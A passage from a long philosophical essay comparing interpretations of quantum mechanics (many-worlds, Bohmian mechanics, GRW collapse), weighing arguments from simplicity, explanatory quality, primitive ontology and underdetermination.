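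The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar point in *Many Worlds in Context* (2009). A very short program can generate all the whole numbers by counting upwards, but a typical hundred-digit number takes about 330 bits to write down, so the whole set is simpler than most of the numbers in it. In the same way, the equation that generates every branch may be simpler than a description of one branch. Tegmark also stresses that unitary quantum mechanics predicts parallel worlds rather than assuming them. General relativity similarly predicts what happens inside black holes, and physicists take that prediction seriously because the theory has succeeded where they can check it.

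The example of the numbers also points to a weakness in the argument. An observer sees one branch, not the whole set, and critics say that a many-worlds program has to be longer to pick out that branch.

Physicists can check by calculation that the Schrödinger equation produces separate branches without an added law. Philipp Strasberg and colleagues did so in a *Physical Review X* paper, which the press presented in October 2026 as evidence that people live in a quantum multiverse. As Antipov (2026) reports in *Добро пожаловать в квантовую мультивселенную* ("Welcome to the Quantum Multiverse"), they solved the equation numerically for one model of a complex isolated system. For slowly changing quantities, measured without microscopic precision, interference between different histories weakened exponentially as the number of particles grew. This supports the claim that branches need no law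 of their own, but it does not favour many-worlds over Bohmian mechanics, which uses the same equation.

Yudkowsky also points out that when astronomers suggested that some nebulae, faint patches in the sky, were distant galaxies, opponents invoked Occam's razor against so many extra stars. The known universe has grown repeatedly since then, and a rule that penalized larger universes would have been misleading each time. Jacob Barandes, who argues in *The multiverse is unscientific nonsense* that talk of parallel universes is speculation, accepts that billions of galaxies were an extraordinary claim, but says telescopes have supplied extraordinary evidence for them, including vast amounts of photographic data. The galaxies therefore show that size is a poor reason to reject a theory, but they don't show that anyone should accept a larger universe when no such evidence can ever arrive.

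### The spaceship beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky gives another example. A spaceship leaves the earth and accelerates to nine-tenths of the speed of light. If the universe goes on expanding as cosmologists expect, the ship will eventually be so far away that no signal from it can ever reach the earth. One hypothesis is that the ship continues on its way, and another is that it vanishes the moment it gets that far. The two give the same predictions for every observation that anyone on earth could make, so their likelihoods are equal.

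Almost everyone finds it far more credible that the ship still exists than that it has vanished. Someone who counts objects should conclude the opposite, since the ship's disappearance would leave fewer quarks and electrons in the universe. But the ship's particles have obeyed the conservation of energy and momentum in every case physicists have examined, and its disappearance would require an additional law, "things vanish when they cross my horizon", which no observation supports. This is the clearest of Yudkowsky's examples, because almost everyone agrees on the answer even though both hypotheses make the same predictions for people on earth. It also shows that a well-supported law can justify belief in something nobody will ever see again.

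On his view, collapse resembles the vanishing ship. The Schrödinger equation describes both parts of the superposition after a measurement, and the collapse postulate is an extra law that deletes the part the observer can't see. The comparison holds only if the Schrödinger equation is as well established for pointers and people as the conservation laws are for spaceships. Physicists have confirmed it for atoms, molecules and some larger devices, but never for a person. Bohmian mechanics keeps the whole wave function and adds particles, so the objection to it has to be that the particles are unnecessary, not that the theory deletes anything.

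### From the formula to the rival theories

In a second essay, *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky says that the comparison between many-worlds and collapse involves strict simplicity, because one could write both hypotheses as computer programs and count the lines of code. A program for GRW needs the Schrödinger equation, the three localisation rules, and values for the rate f and the width d. A program for Bohmian mechanics needs the guidance equation as well as the Schrödinger equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) similarly says that many-worlds keeps all the laws of standard quantum theory except collapse, and does without Bohmian trajectories and their laws.

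Yudkowsky doesn't write out either program. He also leaves open why an observer should see results in the proportions given by the Born rule rather than fifty-fifty. Critics add that a program's length can depend on the programming language.

He supports the preference for shorter theories with the conjunction rule of probability:

P(X and Y) ≤ P(X).

Adding details to a story can only make it less probable. If we add ten details to a story X, and each could be true or false, there are 1024 possible versions. Their probabilities add up to the probability of X, so on average each version has 1/1024 of it.

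Yudkowsky admits that one usually can't apply the conjunction rule directly to mutually exclusive hypotheses, and the quantum case shows why. Let S be the statement that the wave function always follows the Schrödinger equation. Bohmian mechanics is S together with "there are also particles with definite positions". Many-worlds is S together with "there is nothing else". The rule makes each of them at most as probable as S, but it doesn't rank them. If S has a probability of 60 per cent, Bohmian mechanics could have 50 and many-worlds 10 without breaking any rule of probability. The argument about 1024 versions has the same gap, because one version could have nearly all the probability even if the average is 1/1024. Ranking two particular theories requires the further assumption that descriptions of equal length deserve equal priors, which is part of the formula 2⁻ᴸ but not of the conjunction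 rule.

### Waiting for a new prediction

Most physicists have not adopted Yudkowsky's reasoning, and in *The Dilemma* he says that they are correctly following the rules of science. Under those rules, a new theory earns acceptance by predicting something that the old theory does not, and then passing the test. Many-worlds was proposed in 1957, three decades after the textbook account, and made no new prediction that anyone could check, so a physicist who follows the rules will not reconsider it until it does.

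Yudkowsky replies that this is a rule of scientific practice, not probability theory. Bayes' rule uses only a theory's prior and its likelihood, so a theory gets no credit for having been proposed first. He grants that the scientific practice protects science from people who reason from an armchair and add angels to their theories because angels seem elegant, and he doubts that teaching scientists about Solomonoff induction would protect it as effectively. But he still thinks that someone who understands the argument should side with probability theory and accept many-worlds now.

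The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci disagreed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science* (2010), arguing that Bayes' theorem can't settle the dispute because the data don't shift the priors, and that simplicity and beauty have often favoured the wrong hypothesis. He is right about the theorem, since a person can obey every rule of probability and still give the longer theory the higher prior. When Yudkowsky sets "Bayes" against "Science", he counts the 2⁻ᴸ prior as part of "Bayes", but that prior is an additional assumption. Yudkowsky's argument does succeed against the demand for a new prediction, because a physicist who refuses to consider many-worlds until it makes one is also favouring a theory for its age rather than for the evidence.

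### Deutsch's route: explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch thinks that scientists look for good explanations, and that a good explanation is hard to vary because each detail has a role and changing one would spoil the whole. He presented this idea in a 2009 talk, *A new way to explain explanation*, using the seasons as an example. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The storyteller could replace grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, which also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter. Anyone who altered the tilt to fit some other pattern would lose that implication.

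Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, turns this into a method that makes no use of probabilities for theories. He says that an explanation is bad to the extent that:

- it seems not to account for the things it is meant to explain;
- it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good; or
- someone could easily adapt it to account for anything.

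On this account, an experiment never raises the probability of a theory. It supplies a new fact to explain, which counts against any theory that explains it badly. But a theory is refuted only when a rival explains the same things well. In 2011, for example, neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, which relativity forbids. Nobody found new laws that explained the result well, and the cause turned out to be a badly attached optical cable, so relativity survived.

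A theory can be worse than a rival without making a false prediction. Suppose one theory allows a detector to click on either the left or the right, without specifying how often, while another predicts that it always clicks on the left. If it clicks on the left every time, both predictions are correct. But the first theory leaves the pattern as a coincidence, and anyone could "explain" anything that way.

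Deutsch holds that scientists reject the overwhelming majority of possible theories without testing them, because they are bad explanations. Infinitely many formulas fit any set of data, but a formula is not an explanation, and scientists are doing well if they have two good explanations of the same thing. In his view, then, the fact that two theories make the same predictions is no reason to treat them as equals.

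Deutsch then argues that the rivals of many-worlds explain less. Textbook collapse does not describe what happens physically between measurements or during a collapse, and it suffers from the measurement problem. He objects to GRW and Bohmian mechanics because of how they use chance. If a theory gives "up" a probability of 64 per cent, every sequence of results is still possible in a finite series of atoms. To test the theory, physicists add a rule that they should regard it as being in trouble if the frequencies differ too much from 64 per cent. Deutsch says this rule cannot be part of an explanation of nature, because it is about how scientists should behave. GRW and Bohmian mechanics both depend on the rule, since GRW has random localisations and Bohmian mechanics has random starting positions. Many-worlds is deterministic, and Deutsch claims that rational gamblers who accepted it would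 bet as the Born rule recommends, without assuming any probabilities, though many philosophers dispute this.

The argument about chance has a drawback, because it counts against every theory with a fundamentally random law, whatever the evidence for it. Deutsch accepts that a suitable interference experiment could refute many-worlds, but even then he would treat the random-looking results as a new problem rather than accept a random law as the solution.

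Deutsch's criticism of Bohmian mechanics is more direct in his earlier *Comment on "'Many Minds' Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics" by Michael Lockwood* (1996). Bohmians say that the wave function guides a single universe of particles. Deutsch compares the wave function to a landscape of grooves, with the particles in one of them, and asks what the empty grooves are. He argues that they can't be a mere calculating device, because they affect one another and the occupied groove. In principle, physicists could run a computation in the empty grooves and observe the result. The empty grooves obey the same laws as the occupied one, so he concludes that they too are universes, and that Bohmian mechanics is one of the "parallel-universes theories in a state of chronic denial".

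The imagined computation works only while the grooves can still interfere, as they do inside a quantum computer. It shows that the wave function has physical effects, which many Bohmians accept. After decoherence, the empty grooves no longer noticeably affect the particles, and the argument that they contain people is that they have the same structure and follow the same laws as the occupied one. Bohmians answer that only particles make up people and tables. If Deutsch is right, Bohmian mechanics contains everything in many-worlds and adds particles, which would be redundant by his standard and extra code by Yudkowsky's.

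The two standards are closely related. The blog Thinking Complete says that "hard to vary" seems very similar to simplicity, and a theory with fewer adjustable parts can be changed in fewer places. But the standards lead to different conclusions. Yudkowsky's method makes many-worlds much more probable than collapse. Deutsch says only that many-worlds is the best explanation now available, and he expects even the best fundamental theories to be false. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one of them must be false.

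### The comparison with Copernicus

Supporters of many-worlds often compare it to Nicolaus Copernicus's sun-centred model of the planets. An astronomer can describe everything in the sky from a frame in which the earth stands still, just as a physicist can predict the result of every experiment so far by treating measurement as a special process. Supporters say that in both cases people complicate simple mathematics to keep themselves at the centre.

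In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies quantum computing, grants that many-worlds does not violate Occam's razor. He also grants that it is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics for anyone who takes the theory to describe the whole universe and assumes that no new discovery will change the picture. But he thinks the comparison with Copernicanism fails in two ways.

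Aaronson calls the inference to many worlds "brittle". Physicists know of possible discoveries, such as evidence of a physical collapse process, that would make it reasonable to believe in one world again, whereas it is hard to imagine one that would make it reasonable to put the earth back at the centre. Aaronson finds GRW, one theory of collapse, unattractive, but he takes the general possibility seriously because nobody fully understands how gravity fits with quantum mechanics. He does not doubt quantum theory at the scales where physicists use it, and had bet $100,000 that large quantum computers are possible. But he would give odds of about 50/50 on whether the theory extends to everyday objects and the gravitational field of the whole universe.

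The conjunction rule applies directly here, because many-worlds implies that the Schrödinger equation always holds. Someone who gives this a probability of one half can't give many-worlds more than one half, however badly Bohmian mechanics does in comparison. Yudkowsky could reply that an exception to the equation takes extra bits to describe, so a law without exceptions deserves the higher prior until an experiment finds one. But there are many possible exceptions, and their probabilities add up. Newton's law of gravitation was also simple and had worked nearly everywhere, and it failed for Mercury's orbit.

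Aaronson's other reason concerns the charge of self-centredness. Putting the earth at the centre looks arbitrary because one can imagine flying above the solar system and watching the earth circle the sun with the other planets. He finds no comparable place from which to see that one's own branch is nothing special, because an observer who saw all the branches from outside would violate the linear laws that the branches depend on. The nearest substitute would be an interference experiment on a conscious person, and he is not sure that this is possible even in principle.

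Tegmark had already described a different kind of outside view. He contrasts a frog, representing an observer living in the world, with a bird, representing a physicist studying the equations that describe it. In the bird's view there is one wave function, and nothing in the mathematics marks any branch as special. But this is a view of the world only if the wave function describes the world completely, which Bohmians deny.

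## The case that clarity requires more than the wave function

John Bell also preferred some versions of quantum mechanics to others, but he ranked them differently from Yudkowsky and Deutsch. In 1987 he concluded that either the wave function, as given by the Schrödinger equation, "is not everything ...". Bohmian mechanics adds to the wave function, and GRW changes the equation. Many-worlds does neither, and according to *Many Worlds?* (2014), Bell found it obscure and vague.

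People who follow Bell say that a physical theory should state what exists and how it behaves, and that a wave function alone does not do this. Sometimes they mean that a theory without such a statement is not yet intelligible, so nobody can ask whether it is true. At other times they mean that their own theory explains the facts better and is therefore more likely to be true. They rarely claim that their theories are shorter.

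### What the 64 per cent is a probability of

Bell's choice needs a reason for leaving out many-worlds, and Maudlin (1995), in *Three Measurement Problems*, gave one. His trilemma about measurement allows a physicist to deny that measurements have single results. He argues that a further trilemma blocks this way out. These claims cannot all be true:

- The wave function specifies all the physical properties of a system.
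- The wave function always follows a deterministic equation.
- Measurements that begin with identical wave functions sometimes have different results, with the probabilities that the Born rule gives.

Suppose a physicist measures a hundred atoms, each in the state 0.8 (up) + 0.6 (down), which gives a 64 per cent chance of up. If the wave function evolves deterministically, all hundred measurements end with the same wave function, and if the wave function is a complete description, they all have the same outcome. Bohmian mechanics allows different outcomes because the particles start in different places, and GRW does because its law involves chance. In many-worlds, every measurement does end the same way, with both results. Maudlin asks what the 64 per cent would then be the probability of. It cannot be the chance that the up branch exists, because both branches are certain to exist, or the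 chance that the observer ends up in that branch, because the observer has a successor in each.

Bricmont's *Why Bohm and Only Bohm?* (2023) makes a similar point by counting branches. Each measurement has two possible results whatever the amplitudes are, so a 64/36 atom produces the same tree of branches as a 50/50 atom. After a thousand atoms, the sequences with 600 to 680 ups carry about 99 per cent of the weight but make up fewer than one in a billion of all sequences. If each sequence is one world, almost all the observer's successors see roughly half the atoms go up and conclude that the Born rule is false.

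Wallace's view that branches have no exact number undermines this count, but it doesn't answer Maudlin's question. Deutsch and Wallace try to answer it by arguing that rational people would bet according to the weights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they assume a rational person doesn't care about having more successors as such, when rationality may not settle that any more than it settles whether several happy children are better than one. A many-worlds physicist could instead add the Born rule as a postulate, arguing that nothing else explains the observed frequencies if many-worlds is true. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) replies that many-worlds itself needs support, and that if its best version rests on an unexplained postulate, physicists should look for a better theory.

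If Maudlin is right, many-worlds does not predict the observed frequencies, so it is not empirically equivalent to its rivals, and physicists can reject it without appealing to any theoretical virtue. If a postulate can make the weights behave as probabilities, many-worlds makes the same predictions as its rivals, and the remaining complaint is that it explains less. That is a reason to doubt that many-worlds is true only for someone who thinks better explanations are more likely to be true.

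### Matter in space

Bricmont thinks there is a deeper problem behind the measurement problem. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a quantum event determines whether a cat lives or dies, and the cat's wave function becomes a superposition of "alive" and "dead" parts. People ask how one of the parts disappears, but Bricmont points out that neither part is a cat. A cat occupies three-dimensional space, whereas the wave function of N particles is a function on a space of 3N dimensions, because it assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the particles. For an object with 10²³ particles, that is 3 × 10²³ dimensions. Even if a collapse left only the "alive" part, the theory would still not specify what the cat consists of.

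Allori, Goldstein and colleagues (2007), in *On the Common Structure of Bohmian Mechanics and the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber Theory*, call the missing element a primitive ontology, meaning the matter in space and time that a theory is fundamentally about and that makes up tables and pointers. They explain the idea with a program that simulates the universe. The programmer has to decide which variables the program should output and which it only needs for its calculations. A Bohmian program outputs the paths of the particles and uses the wave function to calculate them. This changes Yudkowsky's comparison, since a many-worlds program is shorter partly because it stops at the wave function and so, on this view, does not yet output a world.

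Many-worlds physicists reply that a table is a pattern, and that a pattern in the wave function is enough to make one. Allori and colleagues suspect that this seems easier than it is, because when a wave function is concentrated on arrangements in which a pointer points to "up", people picture the pointer and forget that the theory needs a rule to connect the wave function with anything in space. Neither side has evidence that the other lacks. The dispute is about what makes a theory intelligible, so the argument gives someone who already understands Wallace's account no reason to believe in particles.

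The demand to keep "measurement" out of the basic laws is less controversial. Maudlin compares the textbook collapse rule to a law that holds except when it is cloudy, with no definition of how many clouds count as cloudy. This is also a demand for clarity, but it counts only against the textbook account, because many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics and GRW all meet it.

### What the particles explain

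Bohmians also explain interference with the particles that give a pointer its definite place. When physicists fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits, each electron makes a single spot on a screen, but together the spots form bands. According to Bohmians, each electron goes through one slit while its wave goes through both. Beyond the barrier, the two parts of the wave reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, and under the guidance equation the electrons move away from the places where the wave cancels. If the electrons start in quantum equilibrium, the spots follow the banded pattern of |ψ|². Closing one slit changes the wave, and therefore the paths of electrons that go through the other.

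The results look random because nobody can know the starting positions more precisely than the wave function allows. *John Bell's varying interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2014) calls this a serious weak point because the theory must postulate a statistical distribution over many possible trajectories but treats only one as real. Reinhard, in *Reply To*, a comment at a 2015 workshop, adds that any probabilistic theory can be made deterministic by moving its randomness to the beginning of time.

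Valentini (2024) answers in *The trouble with pilot-wave theory* that the distribution need not be a postulate. (Pilot-wave theory is another name for Bohmian mechanics.) In computer simulations, particles that start with a different distribution usually approach the one given by the Born rule, and the particles in today's laboratories have had since the big bang to do so. Some special starting conditions never lead to the Born rule, and he excludes them because observation does not support them. If he is right, Bohmian mechanics explains the Born rule, but many Bohmians still assume it.

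Adding something to the wave function isn't always enough. Van Fraassen proposed an interpretation in which the wave function never collapses but a measuring device still has a definite reading, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Maudlin objects that the reading has no influence on later events. An atom that has just gone up through one magnet will always go up through a second with the same orientation, but the uncollapsed wave function still gives this a probability of 64 per cent. Bohmian mechanics predicts the result correctly because the atom is now in the upper beam, where only the up part of the wave guides it. Maudlin's objection is about accuracy, so it doesn't depend on theoretical virtues.

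### The empty branches

Brown and Wallace (2008), *Solving the measurement problem*, give a more careful version of Deutsch's charge that Bohmian mechanics is a parallel-universes theory in denial. They start with an atom that is definitely up, so the measurement result is predictable. The measurement ends with a single wave packet that has the structure of a pointer at "up", and they argue that this packet is enough to account for the result. For an atom in a superposition, the final wave function contains the same packet and another with the structure of a pointer at "down". The particles are in only one of them, but this does not change the other. If a packet is enough in the predictable case, then both results exist here as well.

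Peter Holland, a defender of pilot-wave theory, rejects the argument's first step. He holds that a wave packet without particles contains no pointer, even when the result is predictable. Brown and Wallace reply that what an object is made of should not matter. Physicists who found an object made only of the field that holds quarks together would not call it immaterial.

Another reply is that the wave function is more like a law than a thing. Nobody thinks that a law contains people, so on this view the wave function wouldn't contain any. *Pilot-Wave Theories as Hidden Markov Models* (2026) recalls that Bell wanted people to think of the wave function as "a real objective field", but Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì treat it as part of the laws of motion, and Callender (2014) develops a similar view in *One World, One Beable*. Brown and Wallace object that the wave function changes over time, could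 have been different, and has an enormously complicated structure, none of which is typical of laws. Goldstein and his colleagues hope that the wave function of the whole universe will turn out to be unique and unchanging, which Brown and Wallace regard as speculation about an unfinished theory of gravity.

Valentini had replied in *De Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Theory* (2008) that the mathematics describes many possible trajectories, but the system follows only one. A gravitational field likewise determines a path for every place where a small body might start, but nobody infers that there is a body on every path. Callender, in *Can We Quarantine the Quantum Blight?*, adds that extending Bohmian mechanics to quantum fields is not trivial, as it would be if the theory were merely many-worlds with one branch marked.

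*Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) points out that the charge of denial depends on the assumptions that many-worlds already accounts for what people observe, including the Born rule, and that a pattern in the wave function can be a person. Anyone who accepts both should regard the particles as redundant and favour many-worlds as simpler. But those who reject the second will see no extra people in Bohmian mechanics, so simplicity can't settle this dispute until the parties agree on what makes up a person.

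### A frame that no experiment reveals

According to special relativity, observers who move differently can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, and none of them is uniquely right. Bohmian mechanics, however, requires a preferred frame, a privileged way of ordering distant events in time. Suppose two entangled atoms, whose spins always come out opposite, travel to distant magnets, and each atom is in the top half of its own wave packet. If the left magnet acts first, the left atom goes up and the right atom then has to go down. If the right magnet acts first, the right atom goes up and the left atom goes down. Since the outcome depends on which magnet acts first, there must be a fact about which one does.

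No experiment on atoms in quantum equilibrium can reveal this frame. Over many pairs, the atom on each side goes up half the time and the two always go in opposite directions, whichever magnet acts first. Valentini shows that influences between distant particles generally average out in this way, so nobody can use them to send a signal.

Critics compare the preferred frame to the ether that Hendrik Lorentz kept after experiments had failed to detect it. But unlike Newton's absolute velocity, the preferred frame affects what happens, because it determines which way each atom goes. The objection concerns coherence with the rest of physics, and it bears on whether the theory is true, since the evidence for relativity seems to count against any theory that needs such a frame.

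Bohmians answer with a theorem that Bell published in 1964. It assumes that each measurement has a single result and that physicists' choices of what to measure are independent of the particles' earlier states. Under these assumptions, a theory can match the quantum predictions for entangled pairs only if it allows faster-than-light influences. Bricmont therefore counts it as a merit of Bohmian mechanics that it makes these influences explicit. Many-worlds escapes the theorem by denying that measurements have single results. But faster-than-light influence does not always require a preferred frame. According to Allori and colleagues, Roderich Tumulka has built a relativistic version of GRW without one, based on Bell's flashes, for non-interacting particles. Valentini answers that the frame is hidden only in quantum equilibrium, and that particles outside equilibrium could reveal which distant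 events are simultaneous.

### Electrons that stand still

Some physicists dislike the particle paths in Bohmian mechanics. The guidance equation implies that the electron in a hydrogen atom is at rest when the atom is in its lowest energy state, which Bohm and Basil Hiley found contrary to physical intuition. The particles can also change direction when no ordinary force acts on them, and the wave moves the particles but is not affected by them.

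Valentini replies that these intuitions come from Newton, whose law gives a particle's acceleration. De Broglie's law gives its velocity, so there is no reason to expect Newtonian paths, just as nobody expects them from general relativity. A 2025 experiment with light in waveguides also concerns particles at rest where physicists expect motion.

This defence weakens a different argument for the theory. Bricmont recommends Bohmian mechanics partly because, like classical physics, it contains particles that move. If familiarity is a reason to believe in the particles, their unfamiliar motion is a reason for doubt, and if it isn't, Bricmont's argument is somewhat weaker.

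The paths also raise a problem of underdetermination within Bohmian mechanics. Callender explains that adding any flow without sources or sinks, divided by |ψ|², to the guidance equation changes the particles' paths but not their distribution, so every prediction stays the same. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì defend the original equation by its symmetry, and Callender expects ordinary scientific considerations of this kind to narrow the choice. Since all these equations are equally clear about what exists, Bohmians who say that one of them is true have to rely on some virtue other than clarity.

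### One law for atoms and pointers

Collapse theories avoid several of these difficulties. They describe one world, without added particles or full-sized empty branches. A single law with built-in chance governs both atoms and pointers, so these theories need no special starting distribution. Experiments could also show that a collapse theory is wrong, so physicists need not rely on their priors forever. Being testable makes a collapse theory easier to assess, but no more likely to be true.

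Bricmont considers collapse theories ad hoc because their supporters chose the rate and width of the collapses to avoid conflict with experiments, not because of any positive evidence. Callender notes that searches for the X-rays that collapses should produce have already ruled out some values of the rate and width, and that supporters can switch to others. This complaint is about a lack of internal coherence, and it concerns truth, since a theory gains little support from passing tests it was adjusted to pass.

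Bricmont also objects to collapse theories' accounts of what exists, using a thought experiment of Einstein's. Someone divides a box containing one particle and sends one half of the box to New York and the other to Tokyo. In Bohmian mechanics, the particle is in one half all along. If GRW describes a density of matter, half the particle's matter is in each city until somebody in New York checks for the particle, and then all of it is suddenly in one place. If GRW describes flashes, there is almost certainly nothing in either half until flashes appear in a detector. Bricmont calls both pictures unnatural, but says physicists might have to accept one if an experiment favoured GRW over ordinary quantum mechanics.

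The most serious objection to collapse theories is the problem of tails, the traces of other results that a GRW localisation leaves in the wave function. Maudlin notes that GRW must count a wave function that is almost entirely at "up" as a result of "up". He considers this defensible, since people say that a liquid has a certain temperature even though a thermometer has a minute chance of showing another. But a collapse leaves most of the structure of the "down" part intact. If the right structure is enough to make something a pointer or an observer, as Brown and Wallace argue, then the tail contains an observer who sees "down", and GRW also describes many worlds.

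A primitive ontology gives collapse theorists a reply. With the marks a centimetre apart, the chance that the next flash occurs at "down" is a decimal with more than four billion zeros after the point. If matter consists of flashes, there is almost certainly no pointer there. If matter is a continuous density, an extremely thin pointer remains, and supporters have to say that so little matter doesn't count. But both replies reduce the theory's advantage in simplicity. Tumulka (2011) observes in *Paradoxes and Primitive Ontology in Collapse Theories of Quantum Mechanics* that part of the reason for GRW was to avoid adding anything to the wave function, and that someone willing to add something could have chosen Bohmian mechanics.

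Allori and colleagues also show that no experiment could distinguish the flash version from the density version. Both use the same collapsing wave function, so any written result appears in the same place in both. Yet they describe very different worlds. In the flash version, with GRW's original constants, a living cell might contain as few as one flash an hour and otherwise be empty space. Both versions state exactly what exists, so clarity gives no reason to prefer either. Bell chose flashes because they brought the theory closer to relativity.

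## The case that there is no tie to break

Yudkowsky, Deutsch and Bell's followers disagree about which version of quantum mechanics deserves belief, but all of them appeal to something other than the data to decide. Some philosophers think this is a mistake because there is no tie to break. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that theories tie only relative to what people can measure and assume at the time. Others suspect that two theories that provably always make the same predictions are one theory in two notations. David Wallace objects that Bohmian mechanics and collapse theories fail to reproduce most of what quantum mechanics predicts, including the colour of the sky.

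### Ties that later knowledge can break

Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, describes two more of Laudan and Leplin's examples, besides Brownian motion, in which the evidence for a theory differs from its observable consequences. In one, somebody claims that regular reading of scripture brings on puberty in boys, and makes a thousand boys read it from the age of seven. By sixteen, all of them have reached puberty. The claim implied this result, but the result doesn't support it. The boys would have reached puberty anyway, so the likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes' rule is about 1.

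Evidence can also support a claim that doesn't imply it. The theory of continental drift implies that every region once had a different climate, and that the magnetism of its older rocks should point in a different direction from that of its recent ones. Geologists have found this difference in magnetism. This evidence supports the theory, and through the theory the claim about climate, even though the claim about climate implies nothing about magnetism.

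Pablo Acuña applies this reasoning to quantum mechanics in *Charting the landscape of interpretation, theory rivalry, and underdetermination in quantum mechanics*. A future theory of quantum gravity might contain one of the present rivals as a special case and exclude the others. Evidence for the wider theory would then favour that rival, even if the rivals agreed about every quantum experiment. Acuña offers this only as a possibility, and it doesn't break any tie now, because physicists have no accepted theory of quantum gravity. He doesn't count collapse theories as tied, because their predictions differ from the others'.

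Better measurements might help too. David Bohm conceded in 1952 that his theory and the textbook account are not exactly equivalent, because the wave function collapses in the textbook account but not in his. He compared the chance of seeing any effect of the uncollapsed part to the chance that a kettle on a fire will freeze. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, remarks that physicists could once have said the same about distinguishing a molecular theory of heat from one without molecules. They succeeded once they looked at other kinds of systems. But many-worlds also keeps the uncollapsed part, so an experiment that detected it would count against textbook collapse without deciding between Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds.

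### One theory in two notations

John Norton, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, starts from the fact that philosophers can prove in a single journal article that two theories agree on all observations. Each theory has endless observable consequences, so nobody could compare them one by one, and the proof needs a compact description of what each theory predicts. In practice, such a description has to use the theory's own central concepts, because any concept it could leave out would be unnecessary. The proof therefore has to connect the concepts of one theory with those of the other, which is likely to be manageable only if the two theories have very similar structures.

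If two theories can be translated into each other without loss, they are probably the same theory. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, the two quantum theories of the 1920s, can be translated this way. If one theory has extra structure that its rival doesn't need to make the same predictions, that structure probably corresponds to nothing in the world. Lorentz's ether theory, for example, includes a state of rest for the ether, while Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions about moving clocks and rods without it. Norton accepts that nothing compels a person to give up the extra structure. He concludes only that "one theory in two notations" remains a serious possibility for every pair of theories with a short proof of equivalence.

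Norton treats contrived rivals differently, such as the claim that God created the world in 4004 BC complete with its fossils. Its defenders use ordinary geology to work out which fossils there should be, and then deny the history that geology describes. Norton says that the fossils strongly support the long history and give no reason to prefer 4004 BC to 8008 BC or last Tuesday. In terms of odds, this is a point about priors. "The world began in 4004 BC" gives almost no probability to these particular fossils. Adding "with exactly these fossils" raises the likelihood, but the hypothesis is then one of a vast number of equally arbitrary ones, which have to share whatever prior probability the shorter claim had.

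Norton's argument is hard to reconcile with Laudan and Leplin's. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, point out that reasoning like Norton's makes it presumptively right to treat equivalent rivals as a single theory, while reasoning like Laudan and Leplin's suggests that it is never right. Two theories can't be the same if future instruments might tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* add that there is no guarantee that a formulation exists that keeps only what two rivals share.

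Norton takes no side on Bohmian mechanics, but he describes how a critic could call its particle positions superfluous. On this view, a position shows up only when somebody measures it, and the wave function already contains everything needed to specify the result, so Bohmians have merely projected the position back to earlier times. But the comparison with absolute velocity is weak. Nothing that happens depends on which absolute velocity is the true one, whereas in Bohmian mechanics an atom's position determines which way it goes. A silver atom that lands up must have started in the top 64 per cent of its wave packet. Also, nobody disputes the meaning of the theory that remains when absolute velocity is removed, but removing the particles leaves an uncollapsed wave function, whose meaning is the subject of the dispute.

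### Why Acuña counts several theories

Acuña counts the quantum rivals as distinct theories partly because of a test from the philosopher Laura Ruetsche. To pass it, a theory must determine, for each state of a system, which statements giving definite values to the system's quantities are true. The mathematics that the textbooks share fails this test, because it gives the probability that a pointer is at "up" without settling whether it is there. Many-worlds and relational quantum mechanics settle this in different ways. Acuña therefore holds that physicists have built different theories from a common template that is not yet a theory.

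The Stone–von Neumann theorem may seem to support Norton instead. According to the theorem, if position and momentum obey the same basic algebraic rules in two versions of quantum mechanics, either version can be translated into the other without loss. This is one way to explain why matrix mechanics and wave mechanics are the same theory. Acuña replies that the theorem applies only to the shared template. Two physicists can use mathematics that can be translated back and forth and still disagree about what exists, so the translation doesn't show that they hold the same theory.

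Acuña also argues that Bohm did not build on the template. The template represents each measurable quantity by an operator, a mathematical object that determines which results are possible. John von Neumann proved a theorem about operators that people at first thought ruled out any theory with hidden variables, such as Bohm's positions. Bell gave a simpler argument. In suitable units, measuring an atom's spin along the x direction gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along y. The operator for the sum of the two quantities allows only the results +√2 and −√2. If each atom carried hidden values for all three quantities, and the value for the sum equalled the other two values added together, then two numbers, each +1 or −1, would have to add up to √2 or −√2. But they can only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

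Jeffrey Bub, a philosopher of physics, concluded in 2010 that a deterministic theory with hidden variables can't use these operators to represent the properties things really have. Bohmian mechanics doesn't use them that way, because its atoms carry no hidden spin values. Acuña takes this as a reason to regard Bohmian mechanics as a separate theory with its own laws and account of what exists.

The argument seems right about Bohmian mechanics, since a physicist who believes in particle trajectories and one who denies them hold different beliefs, not the same belief in different notation. But the Stone–von Neumann theorem holds only for systems with a finite number of degrees of freedom, as Acuña notes. A field has infinitely many, because it has a value at every point of space, and Wallace thinks the supposed tie breaks down for fields.

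### Why position works for slow particles

Bohmian mechanics and GRW, in their usual forms, are non-relativistic: they describe a fixed number of particles that move much more slowly than light and interact through electric and magnetic forces. Much of modern physics relies instead on quantum field theory, in which the basic objects are fields that fill space, and particles can appear and disappear. Quantum electrodynamics is the field theory of light and electrically charged matter, and the Standard Model extends the approach to the other known particles and to all the forces except gravity.

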